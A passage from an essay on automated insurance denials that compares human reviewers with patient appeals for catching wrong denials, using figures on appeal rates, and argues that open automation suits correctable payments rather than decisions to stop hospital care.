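The other 885 patients would not appeal, so any errors in their denials would stand. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 denials are wrong. Reviewers who catch a third of the errors, as the doctors did with drafted replies to patients, would correct 33 before the letters go out. If patients appeal wrong denials at the usual rate and about 81% of appeals succeed, appeals would correct only nine. About 41 of the 100 patients would have to appeal to match the reviewers. An honest letter might persuade more people to appeal, but probably not that many. Worledge and colleagues report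 that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in Los Angeles, although a judgment can cost them part of their wages. Green also objects to making individuals responsible for requesting review.

Patients who do appeal still have to wait, and the stroke patient might win only after her week of therapy had passed. The insurer could avoid this by paying for her therapy until a clinician decided her appeal, much as Washington requires during some independent reviews. It would then bear most of the cost of its software's mistakes, but only for patients who appeal.

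Open automation therefore makes most sense where a later payment can correct a mistake, as with a delayed suitcase or a doctor's bill above a fixed fee. It is a poor way to decide when to stop hospital care, even where the law would allow it, because a reviewer who catches a third of the wrong denials protects more patients than appeals probably would. If the reviewer catches almost none, patients lose very little protection under open automation, and they at least learn that nobody has read their files.
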